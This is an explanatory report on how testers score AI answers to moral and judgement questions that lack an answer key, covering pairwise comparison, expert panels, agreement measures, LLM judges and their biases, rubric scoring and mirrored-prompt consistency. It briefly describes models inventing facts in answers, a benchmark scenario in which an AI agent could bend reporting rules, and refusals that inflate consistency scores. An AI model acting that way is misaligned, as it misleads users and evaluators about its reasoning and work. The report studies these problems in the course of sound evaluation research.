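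The verdict still matters at the extremes. A fluent, well-organised case for selling the kidney to the highest bidder shouldn't earn a high score just because its steps follow from one another. Someone has to decide which verdicts are unacceptable, and that is also a moral decision, although people may agree on it more easily than on the choice between A and B.

A good argument may also have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. None of the 69 papers tested whether models actually based their verdicts on the justifications they gave. If a model can write an excellent case for whichever patient the user names, a high score shows that it argues well. To assess its judgement, a tester would also have to change a fact that the model had called decisive, such as the length of the wait, and see whether the verdict changed.

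### Marks out of ten and choices between pairs

The simplest way to score an argument is to ask a grader for a mark. Absolute marks can show that two answers are both good or both poor, but graders use scales differently. One grader may give a 6 to an answer that another would give an 8, and if they mark different answers, that gap looks like a difference in quality.

Pairwise comparison avoids this by asking only which of two answers is better. A harsh grader and a generous one can then give the same reply. To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer (or each system that writes answers) a score s. The probability that graders prefer i to j depends on the difference between their scores:

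P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If two systems have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If graders prefer i in 60% of comparisons, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference in scores is ln(1.5), or about 0.4. Software finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Only the differences between scores matter, so researchers usually set one system's score to zero and measure the others relative to it.

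The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one scale of quality explains everybody's choices. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, it predicts that X will beat Z with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Graders with different values can break this pattern. Suppose a third of them rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. If each pair is compared equally often, the model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although every grader has a firm ranking.

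Kilov and colleagues used this method to compare moral reasoning by six language models and by people without philosophical training. Each model responded to the same 12 short scenarios from earlier research, and each of 22 people responded to three of them. Both the models and the people identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and listed any further information they would want. Then 590 people recruited online saw pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of these five tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the human responses for identifying relevant features, which means graders would prefer its response over a human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task.

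For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios that used less morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models now did significantly worse than the untrained people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score of −0.35, or about a 41% chance of being preferred. Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made scenarios had made the models look better by already picking out much of what mattered. That is plausible, but a different group of graders, most of them from the UK, also compared the responses, and new people wrote the human responses that served as the zero point. If those human responses were better than the earlier ones, that would also have lowered the models' scores.

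The second experiment included professional philosophers, and graders didn't rate their responses significantly above those of untrained people on any task. Philosophers may be no better at everyday dilemmas, or the graders, who were members of the public, may not have recognised what was better about the philosophers' reasoning. The researchers also selected the best of several responses to each scenario, partly for persuasiveness, which may have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

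On average, about 73% of the graders who compared the same pair of responses on the same task chose the more popular one. The more popular response always gets at least half the votes, and it would average about 64% if eight graders chose by tossing coins. The graders agreed more than chance would explain, though not by a wide margin.

### A panel of advocates

When recognising a good answer takes training, testers can use a panel of experts who don't know who wrote each answer. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) did this with the examination that lawyers must pass to file cases in India's Supreme Court. They compared the top candidate's answers from 2023 with three models' answers to the same papers. Five advocates who had already qualified marked the scripts blind and in random order, in pairs of one human script and one model script. The rubric covered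 the application of law to the facts, the use of authorities, procedure, depth and language.

These are the marks for the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed by those for the human candidate.

| Grader | Practice and Procedure | Advocacy and Ethics | Leading Cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5 / 73 | 79 / 78.5 | 73 / 73 | 215.5 / 224.5 |
| 2 | 68.5 / 69 | 72 / 70.5 | 63 / 75 | 203.5 / 214.5 |
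| 3 | 68 / 98 | 68 / 70 | 58 / 76 | 194 / 244 |
| 4 | 72 / 85 | 68 / 74 | 58 / 73 | 198 / 232 |
| 5 | 70 / 83 | 73 / 69 | 60 / 75 | 203 / 227 |

On the Practice and Procedure paper, the same human script got 69 from one advocate and 98 from another. A tester who had hired only one of them would have found the model either half a mark or 30 marks behind. Yet all five advocates put the human ahead on that paper and on the total, so they agreed much more about the ranking than about the marks.

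On the ethics paper, three advocates preferred Gemini's script and two preferred the human's, and the averages were almost equal, at 72.0 and 72.4. Most advocates scored the two scripts within a few marks of each other, so the split could reflect scripts of similar quality as easily as a dispute about professional ethics. On Leading Cases, one advocate gave equal marks and the other four put the human 12 to 18 marks ahead. Juvekar and colleagues also describe this paper as a statistical tie, which these marks don't support.

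The advocates' comments help explain where they agreed. They criticised the models for omitting governing precedents, citing cases without explaining their relevance, and padding answers with general principles. Another lawyer can check whether an answer left out a governing precedent, so much of the panel's work was closer to marking an objective question than to deciding what should be done.

The marking may also not have been fully blind. Each advocate received the human script three times, once with each model's. Its recorded marks are the same every time, except for one that appears as both 83 and 85, so the advocates may well have recognised it. Some of the models' answers also contained phrases that identified them as AI, such as "In my capacity as a legal AI". To keep a panel blind, the tester should remove such phrases as well as names, and use several human scripts. Using several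 scripts would also show how the models compare with lawyers other than the year's best candidate.

### Cohen's kappa

Testers often use one number to summarize how much two graders agree. Suppose two graders read the same 100 recommendations about kidneys and accept those they consider adequately argued. Each accepts 60, and they give the same verdict on 70.

| | Grader 2 accepts | Grader 2 rejects |
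|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 accepts | 45 | 15 |
| Grader 1 rejects | 15 | 25 |

Some of this agreement would occur even if they hadn't read the answers. Two people who each accept 60% at random will both accept 36% and both reject 16%, so they will agree on 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as Scott's π, the measure that Chandak and colleagues used for scoring against a key:

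κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

The graders achieved 37.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance. The two measures differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. Kappa uses each grader's own acceptance rate, while π uses the pooled rate.

Kappa depends on how common each grade is. If each grader accepted 90 of the 100 answers and they agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only 0.11, although they agreed more often than before. A tester should therefore publish the table as well as kappa.

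Even the full table doesn't show why the graders disagreed about 30 answers. One grader may have been tired and missed arithmetic errors, or both may have read carefully and disagreed about whether a claim about fairness in each answer was adequate. Kappa is 0.375 in either case, but the remedies differ. A tired grader can be rested or replaced. If both grades were defensible, training the graders until they agree would raise kappa by teaching one of them to apply the other's values.

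### When more than one rating is defensible

A grader may also find two ratings defensible and have to choose one anyway. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied how this affects the choice of an LLM judge. The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater may consider several ratings reasonable or correct. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting graders mark every rating they would accept, and call the marked ratings a response set.

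Suppose ten people grade one kidney recommendation as "adequate" or "inadequate". Three accept only "adequate", three accept only "inadequate", and four find both reasonable but choose "inadequate" when they have to pick one. The forced-choice result is 7 to 3 for "inadequate". If each person instead gives a response set, which includes every rating they find reasonable, seven of the ten accept each rating. An LLM judge that chooses "adequate" is marked wrong against the majority vote, although seven of the ten people would have accepted its rating. The forced-choice result would also be 7 to 3 if seven people had accepted only "inadequate", so those votes can't distinguish the two panels. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, forced choices can't be used to recover the response sets. Adding an option such as "both are reasonable" solves the problem for a yes-or-no rating.

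They then tested five LLM judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The task was to decide which comments a website should block, and judges were scored by how often their ratings led to the same decision as people's. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. The original raters had to choose a single label, and the data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of this combined group would also have accepted "toxic". If the share is 30%, a comment that only 30% of raters called toxic counts as toxic, because 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.51.

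The next table shows the judge that each method would select and, in brackets, how often that judge made the same decision as people.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Selected by agreement with the majority vote | Selected by response sets | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.61) | Mistral Small (0.06) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.61) |
| 20% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.68) | Mistral Small (0.52) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.68) |
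| 30% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.55) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.79) | Mistral Small (0.84) |
| 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.42) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.96) | Mistral Small (1.00) |

The response-set method compares the share of people who accept each label with the judge's figures and selects the judge with the smallest average squared difference. Guerdan and colleagues emphasise the result at 30%, where the usual method picks a judge that does 34% worse than the best one. But at 0% and 20%, the usual method finds the best judge and the response-set method picks a worse one. Changing the formula is therefore no substitute for better data, because the best judge depends on how many people would have accepted both labels, and the original raters were never asked whether they would.

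Guerdan and colleagues also used simulations to test ways to improve the choice of judge. Collecting three human ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the measure of agreement. With one rating per item, 30% of the decisions to allow or block differed from those the whole population of raters would have produced. When raters could mark any combination of ratings as acceptable, one rating per item worked about as well as three ratings without that option.

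### Can a language model be the judge?

An LLM judge can assess thousands of recommendations for less than a panel of surgeons would charge to assess fifty. LLM judges are good at comparing an answer with a key, but the kidney recommendation has no key. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that do well on checkable criteria also do well on other criteria. Three people and five LLM judges rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. One criterion, task quality, was verifiable because it measured whether the answer met the stated requirements. The researchers classed the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content), as subjective.

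They calculated the correlation between each pair of raters' scores, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Criterion | Two people | Two LLM judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |

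Although the same judges rated the same answers on every criterion, their results on task quality would have been a poor guide to their results on the other criteria. On the two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. Checking only the agreement among judges would not have revealed their lower agreement with people.

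Judges can agree because they share a bias. Suppose half the variance in each judge's scores comes from a preference for long answers and the other half is random noise. Any two judges' scores will then correlate at 0.5, even if length has nothing to do with quality. Averaging the scores of five judges cancels most of the noise, so the average tracks length more closely than any single judge's scores do. Models trained on similar text by similar methods could easily share such preferences.

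To test whether averaging helped, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges and one person with the average of the other two people. On task quality, two judges together were already closer to that average than the person was. On linguistic acceptability, averaging five judges raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.38, but the person reached 0.43, and the researchers project that even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only 0.40. On hallucinations, the projected limit for the judges is 0.43 and the person's correlation is 0.44, so the claim that more judges would never catch up depends on a tiny difference there.

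A judge and a person should be compared against the same target, because an average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's and therefore easier to match. On task quality, a single judge correlates at 0.52 with the average of three people, while two people correlate at 0.47 with each other, so the judge looks better than a human. When the judge is also compared with one person at a time, its correlation is 0.42.

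The evidence about advice comes mainly from a separate set of medical questions in three of the languages. When judges chose the better of two answers, kappa was 0.45 between judges but only 0.13 between judges and people. Some of that gap may come from disagreement among the people, which can't be measured because the data don't record who gave each rating. Mukherjee and colleagues also selected a few examples, which they present as illustrations rather than proof. In these, people and judges agreed on facts and widely shared cultural knowledge but differed on advice, where judges tended to overlook whether the patient could afford the treatment, could reach a clinic or needed reassurance.

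The study's results do not show that judges fail whenever values are in dispute. Whether an answer contains made-up content is usually a factual question, even if it is hard to check, so the study's "subjective" category is wider than this report's. Only one of its criteria was verifiable. The gap between judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people also varied greatly by language, from 0.23 in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu.

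*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 134 studies, gives a more favourable picture. Where researchers had compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge that agreed with experts on one task will agree with them on another. Testers need to compare the judge with people on questions of the same kind, and to have several people rate each answer so that they can compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

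### Known biases of LLM judges

Li and colleagues list several biases to check for in such comparisons. A judge may prefer the answer it reads first, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or answers from related models. These biases matter more when there is no answer key, because a polished case for either patient can always look like the better one.

Testers can check for each bias by changing one thing at a time. To test for order effects, they show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If the judge changes its choice in 36 of 100 pairs, those 36 results reflect the order more than the arguments. To test for length bias, they can pad an answer with sentences that add no reasons and see whether its mark rises. Penalising all long answers would be a mistake, since an answer may be long because it deals with more objections.

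The evidence on whether judges favour answers from their own model family is mixed. Mukherjee and colleagues tested for this on the medical questions, where two of the three models that wrote answers came from families that also supplied judges. They found no measurable favouritism after allowing for the quality of the answers and the other judges' assessments. Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer is still a sensible precaution, though a judge might recognise a related model's style.

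An LLM judge may also be inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores for the same material varied between runs, and in the worst case were almost arbitrary. Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't reduce a steady preference for long answers, because that preference appears in every run.

Human graders have some of these weaknesses too. In the 1920s, Paterson complained that neat handwriting swayed examiners. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style between human and model responses may have influenced their graders. They suggest having a model rephrase the human responses so all the answers have a similar style. Rephrasing could also change the arguments, so someone would have to compare the rephrased responses with the originals.

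### Average the ratings or report the spread?

Once several graders have rated an answer, the tester has to decide what to publish. Suppose five experts give one kidney recommendation 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7, and give another 9, 9, 9, 2 and 2. Both average 6.2. That average is a fair summary of the first set of ratings, but it is far from every rating in the second set and hides the split between the three experts who rated the recommendation highly and the two who rated it poorly.

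Averaging is appropriate when graders are trying to measure the same thing and their errors are independent. If five people estimate how many of an answer's factual claims are correct, one person's oversight will tend to offset another's. If each estimate is typically off by 2 claims and the errors are independent, the average of the five is typically off by 2/√5, or about 0.9. The spread of the estimates mainly reflects how hard the task was.

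When graders apply different standards, their average rating depends on how many people of each opinion the tester happened to recruit. Suppose three of the five experts put the length of the wait first and two put the match first. Adding two more experts who put the match first would lower the average mark of an answer that favours A, although the answer hasn't changed. The tester should instead publish the number of graders who gave each rating, along with their reasons and any relevant background, such as whether they are surgeons or patients.

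A tester can find out which situation applies by showing graders each other's reasons and letting them revise their ratings independently. A grader who overlooked a contradiction will usually correct the mark, but one who still thinks A's wait should be decisive will probably keep it. The remaining disagreement reflects the dispute over values better than the original disagreement did, provided that nobody changed a mark just to fit in.

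Some decisions require a single result. A website has to block a comment or leave it up, and a company has to choose one model to release. The tester then needs a rule, such as blocking any comment that half of the raters would accept as toxic, and should choose it before seeing the ratings. With response sets, the rule can also reflect how serious a mistake would be. A hospital might require nine out of ten experts to find a recommendation acceptable, even if fewer than half would have made it themselves.

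## When is a hybrid set-up needed, and how does it work?

A tester needs a hybrid set-up when a good answer takes both correct facts and good judgement. "Who ranks first under the rule?" needs only an answer key, and "Do you think waiting should count for more?" has no facts to check. "Who should get the kidney, and why?" needs marking for both, because a sensible argument for following or overriding the points depends on working out each patient's points correctly. A key that contains only "B" gives a guess and a careful argument the same credit. A single mark for the whole answer can hide errors of fact. For example, an answer that argues well from a made-up waiting time could get 7 out of 10, the same as one with correct facts and a weak argument.

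The word "hybrid" can describe several different arrangements.

| Set-up | What it combines | What it adds | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed grader | Rules in code and an LLM judge | Credit for correct answers in an unexpected form | It needs a correct answer to compare with |
| Rubric | Separate criteria for facts and reasoning | A record of where an answer gained and lost marks | Someone has to choose and weight the criteria |
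| Property check | A contested question and a checkable feature of the answer | A score that needs no agreed verdict | A bad answer can have the feature |
| Side-by-side test | Objective and subjective questions on one subject | A comparison of knowledge and judgement | The two scores have no common scale |

*OpenCompass* uses "hybrid" for the mixed grader. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) use the term for open-ended answers that experts have scored with a numerical rubric.

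### Rules first, then an LLM judge

In the *OpenCompass* cascade, a rule in code grades every answer, and the answers it accepts count as correct. An LLM judge then reads only the answers that the rule rejected. Suppose a tester has 1,000 answers to objective questions about organ allocation. The rules accept 520, and the judge accepts 130 of the other 480, so the accuracy is

(520 + 130) / 1,000 = 65%

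The rules alone would have given a score of 52%, because they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "one and a third" for 4/3. The tester also pays for 480 judgements instead of 1,000.

The platform also has a parallel mode, in which the rules and the judge both grade every answer and either can accept it. If the judge gives the same verdicts in both modes, both produce the same 65%, because an answer passes whenever the rules or the judge accept it, although *OpenCompass* describes the parallel mode as more tolerant. The extra 520 judgements are still useful because they show where the judge rejects an answer that the rules accepted.

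The cascade can't reveal those disagreements, because the judge never sees an answer that the rules have accepted. A rule that searches for "4/3" would accept "The rate can't be 4/3". Suppose 10 of the rules' 520 acceptances and 20 of the judge's 130 acceptances are wrong, and the judge also wrongly rejects 5 answers. The true accuracy is then (510 + 110 + 5) / 1,000, or 62.5%. To estimate such errors, people should grade a separate sample from each step. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers may understate its error rate here, because the cascade sends it mainly answers that are hard to grade.

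Both steps also need an objective standard of correctness. The cascade can check whether a model found the draw-level rate, but not whether A's longer wait should outweigh B's better match. For open-ended tasks, *OpenCompass* has the judge compare an answer with one from a leading closed-source model. The score shows how the two answers compare, and neither has to be correct.

### Splitting an answer into criteria

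A rubric can separate the checkable parts of an open answer from the rest. Suppose a model recommends patient A, gets both totals right and explains that being fair to those who have waited conflicts with making the best use of the organ. But it doesn't state its assumptions, and it claims that A has two young children, which isn't in the question.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
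| Gets the arithmetic right | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Names the conflict of principles | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| States its assumptions | +2 | No | 0 |
| Invents a fact | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The answer gets 4 out of 10. The table shows that it is fairly good but has a serious fault, whereas a reader who saw only the mark would likely think it mediocre.

*MoReBench* (2025) applies this method to 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system has to act on its own, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against one another, reasons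 clearly, gives useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and an answer that does the reverse scores 0. One formula that fits this description is

score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

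with all weights counted as positive numbers. The formula printed in *MoReBench*, taken literally, would reward an answer for meeting negative criteria, which is presumably a slip. On this scale the kidney answer gets 100 × (5 + 3) / 14, or 57, whereas 4 points out of 10 is 40%. An empty reply would get 29, because it invents nothing. Negative criteria make up about a tenth of the total weight in MoReBench, so an empty reply would score roughly 10 there. Testers should therefore publish the formula as well as the weights.

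Yes-or-no criteria also give graders less room to disagree. When two experts checked the criteria for 300 answers, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75. *MoReBench* uses an inexpensive LLM judge, GPT-oss-120b. In the category of answers where the judge did worst, its agreement with the experts was 76 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally.

This kind of scoring favors long answers because they have more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* notes the same tendency in HealthBench, a health benchmark that also uses criteria. The "Hard" version of *MoReBench* therefore multiplies a model's score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of the model's answers in characters. A model that scores 60 with 3,000 characters drops to 20, while one that scores 30 with 1,000 characters stays at 30. This correction is severe, since even an excellent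 answer scores low if it is long.

The correction also changed which models did best. The researchers mainly scored "thinking traces", the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, or a summary of that text. The largest model came first in four of the five model families with the correction, and in none without it. The right ranking depends on the reader, because a committee with time to spare may want every consideration, while a doctor on a ward may want only the three that matter most.

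### How should an LLM judge use a rubric?

MoReBench's judge assesses each criterion separately. Dev and colleagues tested whether splitting up a rubric makes an LLM judge more accurate. They compared five methods on four sets of material that experts had scored: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 long answers about biology, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. They measured error as the average gap between the judge's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. An error of 0.12 would be 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

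These are the errors with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A dash means that the researchers didn't report the combination.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric: the whole rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items: a separate yes-or-no check for each item | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
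| Decomposition: a model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation: software tunes the prompt on synthetic answers | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric did best overall. Where Dev and colleagues found significant improvements over a baseline automatic grader, it reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points. GPT-4.1 with a single rubric also came 3 points closer to the experts' essay scores than three people without advanced writing expertise did. On biology, its 1.5-point advantage over three non-experts could have been due to chance. The comparison with people was very small, but they cost over a thousand times as much as GPT-4.1.

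The elaborate methods sometimes failed badly. On harmful requests, metaprompting gave almost the same error, about 0.44, with four of the five judges, possibly because the rewritten rubric led all four to give nearly every reply the same score. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation fitted the synthetic answers too closely.

These results don't show that testers should avoid separate criteria. Checking items one at a time helped the weaker judges on biology, where questions had up to 22 items. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. The decomposition method was narrower than MoReBench's approach, because a model rather than an expert split the rubric, and software set the weights. The study also left out reasoning models, which may handle long instructions better. Even if one overall score is slightly more accurate, a hospital can't tell from it that the model invented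 two children.

### Is choosing the criteria itself a judgement?

A rubric may look more objective than it is, because someone has to decide what to list, how to word it and how many points each item is worth. Suppose a second kidney answer gets the arithmetic wrong but names the conflict, states its assumptions and invents nothing. It scores 5 points, beating the first answer's 4. If the penalty for an invented fact were 2 points instead of 4, which would also be reasonable, the first answer would win by 6 to 5.

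The wording of criteria can matter just as much. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined the 11,450 criteria for MoReBench's 500 public dilemmas. The experts' instructions were that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 looked for criteria that broke this rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. When the researchers rescored the same answers, the average for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

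The new wording raised every model's score by 16.8 to 20.8 points but had much less effect on the ranking. The top three and bottom three models kept their places. In the middle, GPT-5.4 rose from ninth to fifth and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from sixth to tenth, but only about a point separated fifth place from tenth after the change.

Zhu and Lazar's conclusion that the original scores made models look worse at moral reasoning than they are is partly convincing. They also matched 5,181 pairs of criteria that made the same or a similar point, one written by an expert and the other by a model. The same answers met the experts' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4% of the time. The experts' versions often combined several demands, such as a solution that is both "suitable and humane", or required the answer to explain how a consideration affected the conclusion.

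However, more general criteria are almost certainly easier to meet, and some of the lost detail may have mattered. A philosopher who asks for an explanation of how the long wait affects the conclusion may want exactly that, so an answer that only mentions the wait shouldn't meet the criterion. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Perhaps the small model reasons nearly as well about these dilemmas, but the criteria may also have become too easy to reveal a difference.

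Rubric writers also differ in what they include. Zhu and Lazar asked 11 models to write their own rubrics and compared these with the experts' rubrics on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the experts seemed to have the most points of their own. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 only in an expert's. The experts more often added general duties and effects on careers or institutions, while the models more often added practical steps and balanced framing. These differences suggest that no single list is complete, but the larger count doesn't make the models' rubrics better, because some of their additions are advice about how to reason rather than moral considerations.

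MoReBench tries to show that its rubrics don't favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, experts wrote good reasoning for a randomly chosen conclusion, and other experts did the same for the opposite conclusion. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that chance could easily explain. But this comparison can't detect the most likely kind of bias. Suppose every rubric added 0.2 to the score for one of the two conclusions. Because the conclusions were assigned at random, each group would get the extra 0.2 in about half the cases, and the averages would still be similar. A better test would measure the gap between the two scores in each case, regardless of which is higher, and compare it with the gap between two good arguments for the same conclusion.

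The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify going back to overall marks. A grader who gives an overall mark also decides what matters, usually without writing it down, and may decide differently for the next answer. With a rubric, the tester makes those decisions once, and critics can see them. The tester can also recalculate the scores under other reasonable weights. If patient A's advocate beats patient B's under all of them, the choice of weights didn't determine the result.

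### Consistency across mirrored prompts

Some tests check a property that an answer to a contested question should have whichever side it takes, without grading the argument itself. One such property is consistency across mirrored prompts. These are two prompts that either differ only in a feature that shouldn't affect the answer or present opposite sides of one issue. In the kidney example, one prompt could be "Explain why you believe the longer wait should decide" and the other "Explain why you believe the better match should decide".

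Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, built about 115,000 such pairs from Wikipedia sections with headings such as "Criticism". In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. An LLM judge then rates the two replies from −2 (complete disagreement with each other) to +2 (complete agreement). The final score is

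consistency = 100 × (average rating + 2) / 4

Refusals have fixed ratings. Applied to the kidney prompts, the rules give these results.

| The model's two replies | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour the longer wait | +2 | 100 |
| Each argues for the side named in its prompt | −2 | 0 |
| One reply argues for a side and the other is a refusal | 0 | 50 |
| Both are refusals | +2 | 100 |
| Both favour selling the kidney to the highest bidder | +2 | 100 |

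The last row shows that a model can answer consistently and still answer badly. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score high with values that many people find undesirable. The method doesn't require an agreed verdict because it doesn't assess the model's verdict at all.

Refusals also raise the score of a model that would otherwise contradict itself. Gupta and colleagues say refusals cause much of the variation between models, but their own figures suggest a smaller effect. The last column below is calculated from the others and excludes every pair that contains a refusal.

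| Model | Score | Refused both | Refused one | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 15.1% | 30.4% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 69 |
| Qwen3 235B (instruct) | 42.9 | 0.3% | 2.4% | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 25 |

The gap between Claude and GPT-4o hardly changes. In 15% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 also replied to both prompts that it lacked information. Even if the judge gave all those pairs full marks, the remaining ones would still average about 63. The Claude models therefore seem to have taken the same side far more often, not just avoided the questions.

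The judge probably understates high scores. Gupta and colleagues wrote some pairs of replies to agree completely. The judge gave these pairs an average of 82, while people gave a sample of them 99. When the pairs disagreed completely, the judge gave 8 and people gave 3. Changing the order or style of the replies changed the scores by only a few points.

A low score may not be a fault. A student preparing for a debate may want the best case for each side, and a model that supplies both is doing what the student asked. Although the prompts say "you believe", users often phrase requests that way without wanting the model's own view. A tester who wants even-handed help could use the same pairs to check whether the two essays are equally detailed and persuasive. A model that wrote 600 strong words for the longer wait and three weak sentences for the better match would fail that test, even though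 both essays might reveal the same underlying view. A "mirrored-prompt score" therefore can't be interpreted unless the tester states whether it rewards a steady position or equal help.

### Recognising a dispute and covering its sides

A model can also treat a contested question as open and explain the main positions. *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this on 2,941 questions. For each question, GPT-4 extracted several points of view from web pages on domains such as .edu and .gov, and expanded each into a longer explanation. Three people checked the results, and the researchers removed 767 explanations that at least two of the three had rejected.

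The simpler measure, Dispute Awareness, is the share of answers that acknowledge a debate, as decided by an LLM judge. The measure of coverage, Perspective Diversity, works indirectly. A small language model reads the answer and then calculates how predictable each of the stored explanations is. If the answer already contains much of an explanation, its words are less surprising. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity:

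perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(word) )

where N is the number of words (strictly, tokens) and P is the probability that the small model gives each one. A perplexity of 4 means that the small model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely words. Lower values mean better coverage. The formula in *DebateQA* adds up the perplexities for all the explanations, but the published values are too low to be sums, so they are presumably averages.

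GPT-4o did best among 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, with a perplexity of 3.07, and it acknowledged a debate in 95% of its answers. Qwen2 0.5B, a very small model, had a perplexity of 6.56 and acknowledged a debate in 79%. The models were thus better at mentioning a debate than at explaining it. For the kidney question, an answer that said only "Ethicists disagree about this" would count as acknowledging the debate but would leave out most of both arguments.

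Coverage also closely followed length. GPT-4o's answers averaged 434 tokens and Qwen2 0.5B's averaged 72, and ranking all 12 models by length gives almost the same order as ranking them by perplexity (rank correlation 0.97). Covering more sides takes more words, so this doesn't prove the measure wrong. Xu and colleagues also found that it agreed well with people's rankings of answers (correlation 0.83), but people may prefer longer answers too. To separate coverage from length, a tester could ask every model for 200 words.

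Both measures are based on the assumption that the question deserves a balanced answer. Xu and colleagues warn that a long list of views on climate change could lend credibility to misinformation, and that rewarding awareness of disputes could lead models to present settled facts as open. The problem arises even in the diagram that explains their method, which uses the question "How do crop circles form?" and includes the view that extraterrestrial beings left them. Under the coverage measure, an answer could lose credit for omitting this view, even though there is no good evidence for it.

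Restricting the sources to official and academic websites reduces the problem, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out dissenting and non-Western views. They also removed views that they considered hateful. The tester therefore still makes value judgements, now about which positions count as sides of the debate. Neither measure gives credit for reaching a decision. An answer about the kidney that fairly describes both positions but recommends neither patient could get full marks, even though it wouldn't help a committee that has to choose by noon.

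### Two scores side by side

The simplest arrangement is to ask both types of question and report the results separately. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this for fertility treatment in China. They had a language model write questions about 168 articles from six sets of Chinese rules. After experts removed the faulty questions, 80 objective and 906 subjective ones remained.

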